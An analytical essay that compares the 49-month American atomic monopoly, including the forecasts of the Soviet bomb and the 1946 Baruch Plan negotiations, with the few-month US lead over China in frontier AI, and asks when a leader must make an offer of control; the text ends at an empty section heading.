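# How long technological monopolies last, and when a leader must make its offer: the atomic bomb and frontier AI

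## What a technological monopoly is and why its length bears on an offer

A technological monopoly is a period in which only one country, or one alliance, has a working version of a technology. The best-known case is the American monopoly of the atomic bomb, which lasted about 49 months, from the first test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Many insiders, including Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American bomb project, had expected it to last a decade or more. In artificial intelligence (AI), the United States has a lead rather than a monopoly, because Chinese companies build strong models too. Most estimates from 2026 put that lead over China at four to nine months. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated a gap near the bottom of that range for one Chinese model, while Ahmed (2026),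 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may trail by up to nine months.

A lead is the time by which the front-runner is ahead of the next party, whether or not it holds a monopoly. The leader can use that time to make an offer, which is a proposal to limit the technology, share it or place it under international control. The window for the offer is the period in which the leader can make it, negotiate it and put it into effect before the rival catches up. Because negotiating an agreement and carrying it out both take time, the leader should make its offer well before the window closes.

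### The dates of the atomic monopoly

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Gordin dates the monopoly from the first American atomic test to the first Soviet one. Starting at Hiroshima, on 6 August 1945, would shorten it by only three weeks. The United States, Britain and Canada built the bomb together in the wartime Manhattan Project, but the monopoly counts as American because Washington controlled the weapons by August 1945.

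The end of the American atomic monopoly is less clear-cut, because Stalin's government kept its test secret. An American weather aircraft picked up the first traces on 3 September, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place. Until then, most of the world believed in a monopoly that no longer existed. The National Security Archive attributes the Soviet silence to a wish not to spur the American weapons programme. Gordin adds that Moscow feared an attack before it had time to build up a stockpile.

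The Soviet Union had exploded one device, which is a long way from an arsenal, so it was unclear in what sense the American monopoly had ended. Gordin calls this the problem of specification, because "having the bomb" can mean knowing how to build one, running a reactor, testing a device, holding a stockpile or being able to strike American cities. Most forecasters were vague about which they meant. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) records that the CIA's first estimate, in October 1946, did separate a first bomb, expected between 1950 and 1953, from a stockpile, expected by 1956. The first test is still the natural marker for an offer, because after it no American government could propose to give up something that it alone had.

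### What a rival has to build

An atomic bomb of the 1945 type gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split further nuclei, and in the right material this chain reaction runs fast enough to cause an explosion. The main difficulty is obtaining a suitable fissile material. One option is uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. The other is plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor from the more common kind of uranium. One American plant needed more than five million units of a special barrier to produce its material. War on the Rocks recounts the testimony of an industrialist named Rafferty, who believed the Soviets would need five years to develop the barrier alone.

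Designing the bomb was the easier part. The physics, in Gordin's words, "honestly wasn't too hard", and many American scientists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought they could work it out. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years, and no country since has been faster. But a country starting after Hiroshima knew for certain that a bomb would work, which Steury calls an incalculable advantage.

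AI models come from a different kind of industry. Developers train a model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. They then train it further on tasks such as writing software. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Training a model and running it for many users both take a great deal of computing power, or compute. Anthropic, a leading American developer, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given date.

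Developers also choose how openly to release their models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run, and open source as also including the training data and code. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, stay on their developers' computers, and customers use them through a service. The strongest closed models are American. The strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 was Chinese, but American companies release open weights too, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best of theirs about three months behind the best Chinese one. The gap between open and closed models is therefore only a rough guide to how far China trails the United States.

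Groves argued in 1948 that the Soviet Union would have needed at least a decade even with the complete blueprints of the Manhattan Project, because it would still have had to build the plants. He was wrong about the decade, but the plants were a real obstacle. A copy of an AI model's weights, by contrast, is already the finished product, and whoever has it can run the model on suitable computers without repeating the training. The copier may still be short of compute, since, as scaling01 points out, the number and quality of a country's chips limit how many copies of a model it can run at once and how fast they work.

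### Threshold capabilities and moving frontiers

The atomic bomb was a threshold capability, something a party either has or lacks. The American monopoly therefore ended on a single date, 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb. The United States went on to build more and better bombs, but they could not restore its monopoly.

AI is a moving frontier, a technology that keeps improving, so a follower can stay the same number of months behind for years. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for a model's general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two. Chinese models also improved, but by Epoch AI's count they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), using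 its own tests, likewise found that the best US models usually lead the best Chinese models by roughly eight months.

A gap of this kind rises and falls even when its long-run average is steady. On 4 November 2026, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka put the model 64 days behind the American frontier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The next strong release cuts the gap again, which is why Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the distance between open and closed models as resetting with every release cycle.

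The comparison between the bomb and AI depends on the difference between how long a monopoly lasts and how far ahead a leader is. The American atomic monopoly lasted 49 months and then ended for good. In AI, a country that is eight months ahead this year may still be eight months ahead next year, with something to offer both times. Comparing 49 months with eight therefore doesn't show that the American position in AI is about a sixth as durable.

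On a moving frontier, though, the leader has a separate, short monopoly on each level, which starts when it reaches that level and ends when the follower does. If one particular ability matters most, such as breaking into almost any computer network unaided, that ability is a threshold, and the leader is alone beyond it for months, however long its general lead lasts. The proper counterpart to the 49 months of the atomic monopoly is the time China takes to match a given American level, which depends on the level and the ability. scaling01 judged Kimi K3 comparable to American frontier models at coding, but on a set of hard mathematics problems it was still behind a seven-month-old American model.

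### Looking back and looking forward

A gap in months can mean two things, and confusing them leads to mistakes about how much time remains. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level.

Imaginary country A reaches level 1 on 1 January 2030 and level 2 on 1 July 2030. Imaginary country B reaches level 1 on 1 July 2030. On that day, the backward-looking gap is six months, which anyone can calculate from release dates. The forward-looking gap is the time B still needs to reach level 2. If B reaches it on 1 April 2031, that gap will have been nine months, but on 1 July 2030 it could only be forecast.

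| Date | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 | reaches level 1 | below level 1 |
| 1 July 2030 | reaches level 2 | reaches level 1 (six months after A) |
| 1 April 2031 | at level 2 or higher | reaches level 2 (nine months after A) |

By April 2031 the nine months are a backward-looking gap, since B has just reached the level A had nine months earlier. The forward-looking gap on one date is always the backward-looking gap on a later one. On any given date, the two gaps are equal if the lead is constant. The forward-looking gap is larger if the lead is growing, as country A's is, and smaller if the lead is shrinking.

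Most published figures for AI are backward-looking, because backward-looking figures rest on models that already exist. For Kimi K3, scaling01 distinguished the two kinds of figure and got about 4.4 to 5.3 months looking back, and central estimates of about 8.6 to 8.8 months looking forward, counted from the release of the American model to be matched. The forward figure depends on assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up its own development.

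To time an offer, a leader needs the forward-looking number, which is how long it has before the follower catches up. A leader that uses the backward-looking gap instead assumes that the follower will take as long over the next stretch as the leader did. CIA analysts made that assumption in June 1947. They judged that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942, added the time the Americans had then needed to build a bomb, and arrived at January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet one. The Soviets tested their bomb four months before that date.

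### Why the length matters

A leader that expects a long monopoly can wait to make an offer and ask for more when it does, while one that expects a short monopoly has to make its offer early or bargain after the monopoly has ended. Gordin writes that after 1945, American choices about diplomacy, military deployments and demobilisation all depended on how long the atomic monopoly would last.

The disagreement began before the bomb was built. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the government should release selected information about the project, because a free country could not keep the secret for long. The physicist Niels Bohr went further and wanted full publicity and international cooperation, because he was convinced that the Soviet Union would do everything it could to catch up. Roosevelt and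 Churchill rejected his idea that same month, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Groves (1945) argued for keeping the lead in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, written twelve weeks before the first test. He wrote that if the United States kept its lead in atomic weapons, its future would be much safer and the chances of world peace greatly improved.

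A leader may sometimes have reason to delay its offer. A version of Groves's position appears in the debate about AI. The economics blog Noahpinion argues that China is much more likely to cooperate on AI safety if American capabilities are comfortably ahead, so even someone whose goal is cooperation should want the United States to protect its lead. This is plausible up to a point, because a rival that expects to catch up within months has little reason to make concessions for a share in what it will soon have anyway.

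But that makes the rival's forecast matter as much as the leader's, and the rival has good reason to understate the lead. In November 1947, 21 months before the first Soviet test, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, declared that the secret of the atomic bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". Gordin explains such claims as an attempt to deter an American attack. They would also have made the monopoly seem to give the United States little to bargain with.

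Waiting for a more comfortable lead before making an offer helps the leader only if the lead will hold or grow. If the lead is shrinking, the leader has less to trade with each month of delay. In 1945, even the people with the best access to American secrets could not say how long the atomic monopoly would last.

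## American forecasts of the Soviet bomb, 1944–1949

Few Americans who forecast the first Soviet atomic bomb expected it to take decades. Leslie Groves told the Senate that the Soviet Union might need 20 years, but almost everyone else who gave a date chose 1953 or earlier, and several chose dates before the actual test in August 1949. The official estimate settled on mid-1953, nearly four years too late, and CIA analysts were still repeating it three weeks after the test.

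### Before Hiroshima

One of the first forecasts, and one of the shortest in years, came from Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the bomb project and knew most of its secrets. When they wrote to Secretary of War Stimson on 30 September 1944, they thought the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years, by 1947 or 1948, according to the history pages of OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific and technical information. Houghton (2013) explains in *The Principal Uncertainty* that they feared the Soviets would work in secret if the United States and Britain tried to hide everything. They therefore wanted Washington to publish all but the manufacturing and military details as soon as it had demonstrated the first bomb, which would have put the American offer at the very start of the monopoly.

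Stimson (1945) gave a vaguer forecast in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, which he took to President Truman on 25 April 1945. He wrote that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States would almost certainly not stay alone in it indefinitely.

Five weeks later the Interim Committee, which Stimson chaired and which advised on atomic policy, looked for something firmer. Most of those at its meeting on 31 May conceded that the monopoly could not last long, OSTI records. The next day Stimson asked four executives whose companies had worked on the American plants how long the Soviets would need to reproduce them. Three of them gave figures:

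- Walter Carpenter of DuPont, which had completed the plutonium works at Hanford in 27 months, said at least four or five years, assuming that the Soviets already had the basic plans.
- George Bucher of Westinghouse thought that captured German specialists might get a pilot plant for separating uranium running in nine months, but that a full plant would take at least three years.
- James Rafferty of Union Carbide said at least ten years for a plant of the kind his company ran, or at least three if the Soviets got hold of all the American know-how, by spying or otherwise.

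Stimson had asked about factories, but building a bomb takes more than a factory. The executives also assumed different amounts of help. The committee concluded that the United States was three to ten years ahead in production facilities. Groves heard the same testimony and grew more confident that a Soviet bomb was more than a decade away.

The most accurate forecast of the period came ten days later, from scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory under the physicist James Franck. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States first demonstrated the bomb. Other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level with the United States if it kept working hard. If Hiroshima counts as the demonstration, the shorter forecast pointed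 to a date between August 1948 and August 1949. The Soviet test came three weeks after the end of that range.

They reasoned that Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940 and had enough experience to retrace the American steps. They also thought the United States could not count on monopolizing uranium, because a country covering a fifth of the world's land probably had large deposits of its own.

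Franck and his colleagues also thought that the United States could extend its lead by holding back from demonstrating the bomb. Other countries, they argued, would then enter the race reluctantly and without knowing that a bomb would work.

### Groves and the shorter forecasts, 1945–1946

After Hiroshima, other scientists made the same case. Three hundred of them at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the bomb, signed a memorandum on 7 September 1945 saying it was "highly probable" that another nation could have a bomb "within a few years". Houghton notes that they warned against using the American timetable as a guide, because other countries could now skip much of the experimenting.

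Groves had wider access than any of them, and his forecasts varied a good deal. On 28 September he told a War Department meeting that Russia could master the science in three years. He thought solving the industrial problems would take it five years if it tried hard, while a programme run at an ordinary peacetime pace would need seven to ten. Gordin treats this as a ten-year estimate, but the notes of the meeting don't make clear whether the five years included the three. If they did, Groves thought a determined Soviet effort could produce a bomb in 1950, and if they didn't, in 1953.

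On 9 October Groves told a House committee that a great power starting with "no particular ideas" would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how little it cared about secrecy. On 29 November he told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter", while one that worked openly, with a great deal of help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland, could do it in 5 to 7. His three statements are therefore less contradictory than the numbers alone suggest. The Soviet Union was very unlikely to work openly with American help, so the estimate for a secret program was the relevant one, and it implied a Soviet bomb between 1960 and 1965.

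The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, asked Groves whether this was "a pure guess". Groves answered that it was his guess, based on what it had taken the Americans. He said it might also be too short, and the true figure might be 40 to 50 years. He also told the senators that, as far as he knew, no other country had yet begun the determined effort needed to produce a bomb quickly, and his long forecast rested partly on that belief.

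Others gave much shorter estimates. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress on 18 October 1945 that the Soviets might take six years (until 1951). Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told McMahon's committee that they would have a bomb in three (by late 1948). Early in 1946 Harrison Brown, who had worked on plutonium for the Manhattan Project, warned in a book that the United States might not stand alone "in another three years", or by early 1949, about half a year before the first Soviet test.

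Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican on foreign policy, wrote on 10 December 1945 that Russia could "work out this atom science in perhaps two years". He may have meant only the basic science, though Gordin lists the remark among forecasts of a Soviet bomb. Eleven days earlier, Vandenberg had attended the hearing at which Groves said that other nations could catch up on the basic science in about two years and would then need many more to build a bomb. By April 1946 Vandenberg was writing that the "secret" of the bomb would probably last no more than five years.

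The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz also estimated five years in a 1946 article, which pointed to 1951. They had assessed the incentives, scientific talent, technical ability, starting point and access to uranium of Russia, France, China, Sweden, Switzerland and Argentina.

### The official estimate, 1946–1949

American intelligence first forecast when the Soviets would have an atomic bomb in ORE 3/1, a paper on Soviet weapons in general dated 31 October 1946. By then the United States had put the Baruch Plan, its proposal for international control of atomic energy, to the United Nations. The forecast took up one paragraph. ORE 3/1 said the Soviets might bring a bomb "to the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953, and warned that such projections were educated guesswork.

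Over the next three years the CIA returned to the question several times, and its projections became, as Steury puts it, "more precise but less accurate". In June 1947 its analysts named January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a single bomb. On 15 December they made that date a year later, writing that a bomb before 1951 was almost impossible and one before 1953 doubtful, and that they could not estimate a probable date.

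The press passed this confidence on to the public. On 9 November 1947, three days after Molotov claimed in a speech that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret, Hanson Baldwin of the *New York Times* reported that responsible officials had reassessed the danger. He wrote that much of the urgency of 1945 had gone and that "we still have time", but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than 22 months later.

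By July 1948 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would complete its first atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably in mid-1953. It kept these dates until the Soviet test in 1949. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent them to Truman on 6 July in a memorandum that Burr (2009) has published, and called the earlier date only "remotely possible". He also told Truman that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than the CIA had supposed, but the most probable date remained mid-1953.

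Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee made a more accurate forecast on 23 July 1948, predicting a Soviet bomb by January 1951. It based this date mainly on the assumption that the Soviets were short of suitable uranium. The CIA's analysts also thought uranium was the bottleneck, but the date they considered most probable was two and a half years later.

The American armed services disagreed about when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The Air Force, which would deliver any American atomic bombs, favoured an early date. The Navy, which perhaps feared becoming obsolete in an atomic war, favoured a later one. According to Gordin, both could find data to support what they already believed. *The only completely safe course* (Fay, 2014) likewise finds that the estimates reflected conflicts between rival intelligence agencies, and that these conflicts weakened the estimates' influence on policymakers.

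Prominent insiders were no more alarmed than the CIA. In April 1948 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wrote in a letter that he expected the Soviet Union to have no bomb "for a long time to come". Asked about the letter in 1954, he said, "This was a bad guess." Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory, told a reporter in spring 1948 that the Soviets would need at least four more years, and that he would not be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970. That November the journalist William Laurence, who had reported on the Manhattan Project from the inside, estimated that the American monopoly would last about four more years.

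An inter-agency assessment of 13 July 1949 kept the CIA's dates but added that the Soviets could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if they were using only one method to make fissile material. The same dates appeared again on 24 August, five days before the Soviet test.

On 20 September 1949, 22 days after the Soviet test, a CIA paper again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The analysts responsible made this mistake because they had so little contact with scientific intelligence. On the same day, a panel that included Bush and Oppenheimer reported to the Air Force's chief of staff that its members agreed the radioactive traces collected by American aircraft came from an atomic explosion.

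In October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had made an "error of a few months". This was roughly true of the earliest date in the CIA's forecast, which was ten months after the actual test. McMahon then read out the most probable date, which was 46 months after the test, and Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

### How far off the forecasts were

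The table compares each forecast with the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. An "early" forecast predicted the bomb before that date, and a "late" one predicted it after. Where a forecast gave only a number of years, those years run from the day of the forecast, or from Hiroshima for the forecast by Franck and his colleagues.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Predicted date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
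| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 1947–1948 | 1 to 2 years early |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | August 1948–August 1949 | up to 1 year early |
| Groves, War Department | September 1945 | up to 1955 | up to 6 years late |
| Groves, House | October 1945 | 1950–1965 | 1 to 16 years late |
| Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years late |
| Groves, Senate | November 1945 | 1960–1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
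| Langmuir | late 1945 | late 1948 | under 1 year early |
| Vandenberg | December 1945 | December 1947 (perhaps the science only) | 20 months early |
| Brown | early 1946 | early 1949 | about half a year early |
| Vandenberg | April 1946 | by April 1951 | up to 20 months late |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | about 1951 | about 2 years late |
| CIA, ORE 3/1 | October 1946 | 1950–1953 | 4 months to 4 years late |
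| CIA | June 1947 | January 1950 at the earliest | 4 months late |
| CIA | December 1947 | not before 1951, doubtful before 1953 | at least 16 months late |
| Compton | spring 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps 1970 | almost 3 years late or more |
| CIA | July 1948 to September 1949 | mid-1950 at the earliest | 10 months late |
| CIA | July 1948 to September 1949 | mid-1953 most probably | 46 months late |
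| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | by January 1951 | up to 16 months late |
| Laurence | November 1948 | late 1952 | about 3 years late |

The forecasts that predicted a Soviet bomb too early were all made before the middle of 1946. In every later forecast, even the earliest predicted date fell after the first Soviet test.

### The sliding "five years"

Gordin observes that the people with the most access to secret information tended to predict the longest wait for a Soviet bomb, while less informed people predicted a shorter one and came closer. Groves fits this pattern well. He knew how hard the plants had been to build and, unlike most forecasters, he knew that an Anglo-American trust controlled nearly all the world's known uranium.

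The pattern has large exceptions. Bush and Conant had nearly as much access as Groves and gave one of the shortest forecasts. Groves gave the senators a different explanation, that scientists' estimates depended on how closely they had dealt with the industrial problems. The date of a forecast also mattered. Compton and Oppenheimer, two of Gordin's examples of well-informed people who gave long forecasts, were speaking in 1948, when official estimates had lengthened too. Bush had changed his mind by then or soon after, writing in a 1949 book that informed people now expected a longer wait than they had at the end of the war.

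Gordin's second finding matters more for the timing of an offer. Forecasters kept saying that the Soviet bomb was five years away, even as the years passed. In 1946 Bethe and Seitz gave that estimate, which pointed to 1951. In September 1948 the CIA's most probable date was mid-1953, almost five years off, but the Soviets tested a bomb 11 months later. A government that timed its offer by such forecasts would have believed, every year until the test, that it had about five years left.

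The forecasters also meant different things by the Soviets' "having the bomb". Carpenter meant a plant, and the CIA's analysts in June 1947 meant a single bomb. Groves meant catching up with everything the Americans could do in November 1945. Bush, in 1949, meant both countries having large and comparable stocks of bombs, which could come years after the first test. The forecasters also counted from different dates, such as the day of the forecast or the first American demonstration. The many forecasts of five years therefore supported one another less than they seemed to, because the forecasters were often answering different questions.

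The CIA's date of 1953 would have been about right as a forecast of when the Soviet Union would have an arsenal. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953. That fits the phrase in ORE 3/1 about bringing a bomb "to the stage of production". By September 1948, however, the analysts were explicitly forecasting the first test explosion, which would end the American monopoly, and they still gave 1953 as the probable year.

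Fay partly defends the analysts. He argues that their estimates were ranges of possible outcomes, and that a range of 1950 to 1953 gave policymakers ample information for planning. This is a fair defence of the early end of the range. Officials who had planned for the earliest date in ORE 3/1 would have been wrong by four months, and an offer timed to take effect well before 1950 would still have come during the monopoly. But the CIA gave most weight to 1953, and Fay also says that policymakers relied on their own preconceptions about how long the monopoly would last. Truman thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement, according to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*.

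## The offer of 1946 and the calendar of the Soviet programme

The United States offered to place atomic energy under international control on 14 June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations. The American monopoly was then eleven months old and would last another 38 months. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb ten months before Baruch spoke. The UN talks reached deadlock at the end of 1946, with 32 months of the monopoly left, so they didn't fail simply because the Americans ran out of time.

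The table shows the two calendars side by side. Most of the American and UN dates come from *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress.

| Date | The American offer | The Soviet programme | Months before the Soviet test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 1945 | | Stalin's government creates a Special Committee to run the bomb project | 48 |
| 11 September 1945 | Stimson urges a direct approach to Moscow | | 48 |
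| 21 September 1945 | Truman's cabinet debates the idea | | 47 |
| 15 November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada propose a UN commission | | 45 |
| 27 December 1945 | The Soviet Union publicly agrees to the commission | | 44 |
| 17 March 1946 | Dean Acheson's committee submits the Acheson–Lilienthal report | | 41 |
| 14 June 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan | | 38 |
| 19 June 1946 | The Soviet delegate proposes banning the bomb first | | 38 |
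| 25 December 1946 | | The first Soviet reactor starts a chain reaction in Moscow | 32 |
| 30 December 1946 | The UN commission backs the American approach by ten votes to none | | 32 |
| May 1948 | The commission reports an impasse and asks to suspend its work | | 15–16 |
| June 1948 | | The first reactor for making bomb plutonium starts up in the Urals | 14–15 |
| 29 August 1949 | | First test | 0 |
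| November 1949 | The UN General Assembly suspends the talks | | 2–3 months after |

### Stimson's change of mind

Secretary of War Stimson had at first wanted to use the American lead to press for political change in Russia. In July 1945, at the Potsdam conference, he gave Truman a paper on the Soviet police state in which he advised going slowly on any sharing and looking for ways to use the American "head-start" to bring about that change.

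Seven weeks later Stimson had given this up. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, he wrote that he now thought the Soviets would resent a demand for internal change so much that it would delay the change.

Stimson estimated that the monopoly would last between four and twenty years, and the Soviet test came 13 days before his minimum ran out. He argued that the figure mattered much less than whether the Soviets would be willing partners once they had the bomb. An early approach meant gambling on their good faith, and might let them produce bombs a little sooner. But he thought it riskier for the Americans to keep negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", because the Soviets would grow more suspicious and make an all-out effort to build their own, which would make a lasting agreement much less likely.

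The argument's strength is that it holds for a monopoly of any length. Its weak point is the assumption that an American approach would change what the Soviets wanted. Stimson supported this assumption mainly with a maxim, that the way to make a man trustworthy is to trust him. He also mentioned evidence that Soviet work on a bomb might already have begun.

He proposed that the United States stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. It would also impound the bombs it had if all three governments promised not to use one without the consent of the others. He wanted the proposal to come from Washington, with British backing, because he thought the Soviets wouldn't take a large international conference seriously. He set no date and wrote only that he would act as soon as immediate political considerations allowed.

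The cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. According to the notes in Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), he told his colleagues that the United States had no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Six of those present agreed with him outright, including Acheson, the under secretary of state. Three opposed him, including Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson, who wanted to keep things as they were. Julius Krug, chairman of the War Production Board, and two others agreed with Stimson but wanted to put off any decision for six months.

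The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* describes the cabinet as unenthusiastic, which is a little harsh, judging by these notes. But it also points out that the discussion drifted from Stimson's proposed approach to Moscow onto the separate question of sharing information.

Both sides of this debate used forecasts of the Soviet bomb. Opponents of sharing argued that Russia would take a very long time to build one, and that Britain and America would by then have found an antidote, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Atomic Bomb*. Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson, drew the opposite conclusion in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. He wrote that American control would last twenty years at the very most, and that this should guide policy. Acheson, in his own memorandum to Truman, called secrecy futile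 and dangerous and recommended an immediate approach to Moscow, according to the summary in NonPro Archive's *Pages 15-18 from Truman* (2023). He added that the approach need not disclose much beyond what Washington had already published.

### Nine months from the cabinet to Baruch

James Byrnes, the secretary of state, missed the cabinet debate because he was in London meeting the other foreign ministers. He expected the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with, and Stimson noted in his diary that Byrnes meant to have its implied threat in his pocket. At one tense moment Molotov asked Byrnes whether he had an "atomic bomb in his side pocket", and the conference ended with little progress. According to the Department of Energy, Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon.

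But he was no keener to negotiate about it. On 10 October he told the secretaries of war and the navy that he agreed most closely with Groves. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) records his argument that Washington didn't yet know enough about atomic energy or the future state of the world to discuss cooperation, and should first see whether it could work out a decent peace.

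Two weeks later Byrnes described a visit from Oppenheimer, who thought that Washington should have approached Stalin a month earlier. Byrnes had replied that Oppenheimer didn't know the facts of international affairs. Patterson then reported that the scientists all expected the secret of building a bomb to last only five to fifteen years. The State Department minutes don't show Byrnes disputing that figure. He objected that cooperation depended on free inspection, and American representatives had trouble getting around even in Romania and Bulgaria. This reason for delay didn't depend on a long monopoly, but delay would do little harm only if the monopoly was long. Groves, whose views Byrnes found closest to his own, was about to tell the Senate that a Soviet bomb might take 20 years. Groves also wanted the United States to go on making bombs until it had a workable international policy. Time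 reported that he put the cost at $500 million a year.

Truman accepted part of Stimson's advice. On 3 October he called for international arrangements to renounce the bomb, but he proposed holding the first talks only with Britain and Canada. Public opinion limited his options. In polls that September, about 70 percent of Americans and more than 90 percent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets.

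On 15 November Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a joint declaration, which the Truman Library (1945) reproduces. They stated that no single nation could have a monopoly of the new weapons, and they proposed a UN commission "at the earliest practicable date". Vannevar Bush, who had warned the year before that a monopoly would be short, drafted most of the declaration. He shared Stimson's view of the danger but chose the multinational approach that Stimson had advised against. Byrnes liked that approach because it spared him dealing directly with the Soviets on matters of substance.

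The Soviets agreed to the commission in December, on condition that it answer on security matters to the Security Council, where they had a veto. The UN created it on 24 January 1946. The United States had now arranged a negotiation but had no plan to present. Byrnes asked Acheson to chair a committee on the subject, and Acheson recruited a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company. They took about two months. Baruch, whom Truman appointed in March, then spent nearly three more months discussing and changing the plan. Krug had asked the cabinet for a six-month delay, and the government took almost nine months.

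The delay made the Americans less willing to trade. The army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and Wu cites the argument that the bomb became more valuable to Washington as its other forces shrank. Bush argued similarly in Acheson's committee that if international control came in one step, the Americans would lose their bombs while the Soviets kept their large armies.

### What the stages left in American hands

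Lilienthal's board proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, started from the fact that the monopoly couldn't last. It noted general agreement that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years, so the United States would be giving up something it was going to lose anyway. The board admitted that its plan might speed up the loss, because releasing theoretical knowledge might save a rival a year or so, though it might also make no significant difference.

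The plan needed a long transition. Governments would have to negotiate and ratify a charter, and the new authority would then take over one activity after another. The board expected this to take years but wouldn't say how many. It left the schedule to the negotiators but insisted that control of uranium and other raw materials come first. The American plants, the stockpile of bombs and the Los Alamos laboratory would follow on dates still to be agreed. If the plan broke down during the transition, the facilities and weapons would still be on American soil, and the United States would be "in a favorable position".

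The consultants hadn't wanted to discuss stages because they feared that a timetable would imply distrust of other countries. According to Wu, Bush, Conant and Groves pressed them to add one. Groves wanted the stages spelled out to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". Acheson, who had urged an immediate approach the previous September, saw the stages as a test of whether other countries would keep their word. In his covering letter he pointed out that the plan didn't oblige the United States to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan or when the authority began work.

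Baruch also put control before disarmament. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones after an adequate system of control was operating effectively. Truman wrote to him in July that the country shouldn't "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it.

If the Soviet Union had accepted the plan in December 1946, 32 months of the American monopoly would have remained in which to ratify a charter, staff an authority, survey the world's uranium and begin transferring American plants. Based on that autumn's intelligence estimate, American officials would have expected to have at least three years and perhaps seven. If the Soviets had meanwhile carried on in secret, they would have tested a bomb in the middle of the transition. The United States would still have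 had far more bombs, and in that sense would have kept the board's "favorable position". But it could no longer have offered to give up a weapon that it alone had, and the Soviets would have had much less reason to complete the transition on the terms they had signed.

If the Soviets had kept their word, however, the early stages would have stopped their programme by putting their uranium under the authority. The Americans would then have kept their monopoly past 1949 by agreement, until their turn came to give up the bomb. Much therefore depended on how quickly the authority could get control of uranium, and the plan gave no date for that either.

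The same sequence looked much worse to Soviet leaders. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to surveyors and give up its best route to a bomb in return for American disarmament at an unspecified date.

Even if the plan had succeeded completely, it would have shortened the time a country needed to build a bomb. Baruch told the UN that a country starting from nothing might need several years. Once the authority had spread its plants around the world, a government that seized a plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Members of Acheson's committee accepted this and called the plan a warning device. Baruch thought so short a warning was useless unless punishment was certain, so he proposed that no country should be able to veto penalties for violations. The veto became one of the main points of dispute.

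### Deadlock with 32 months left

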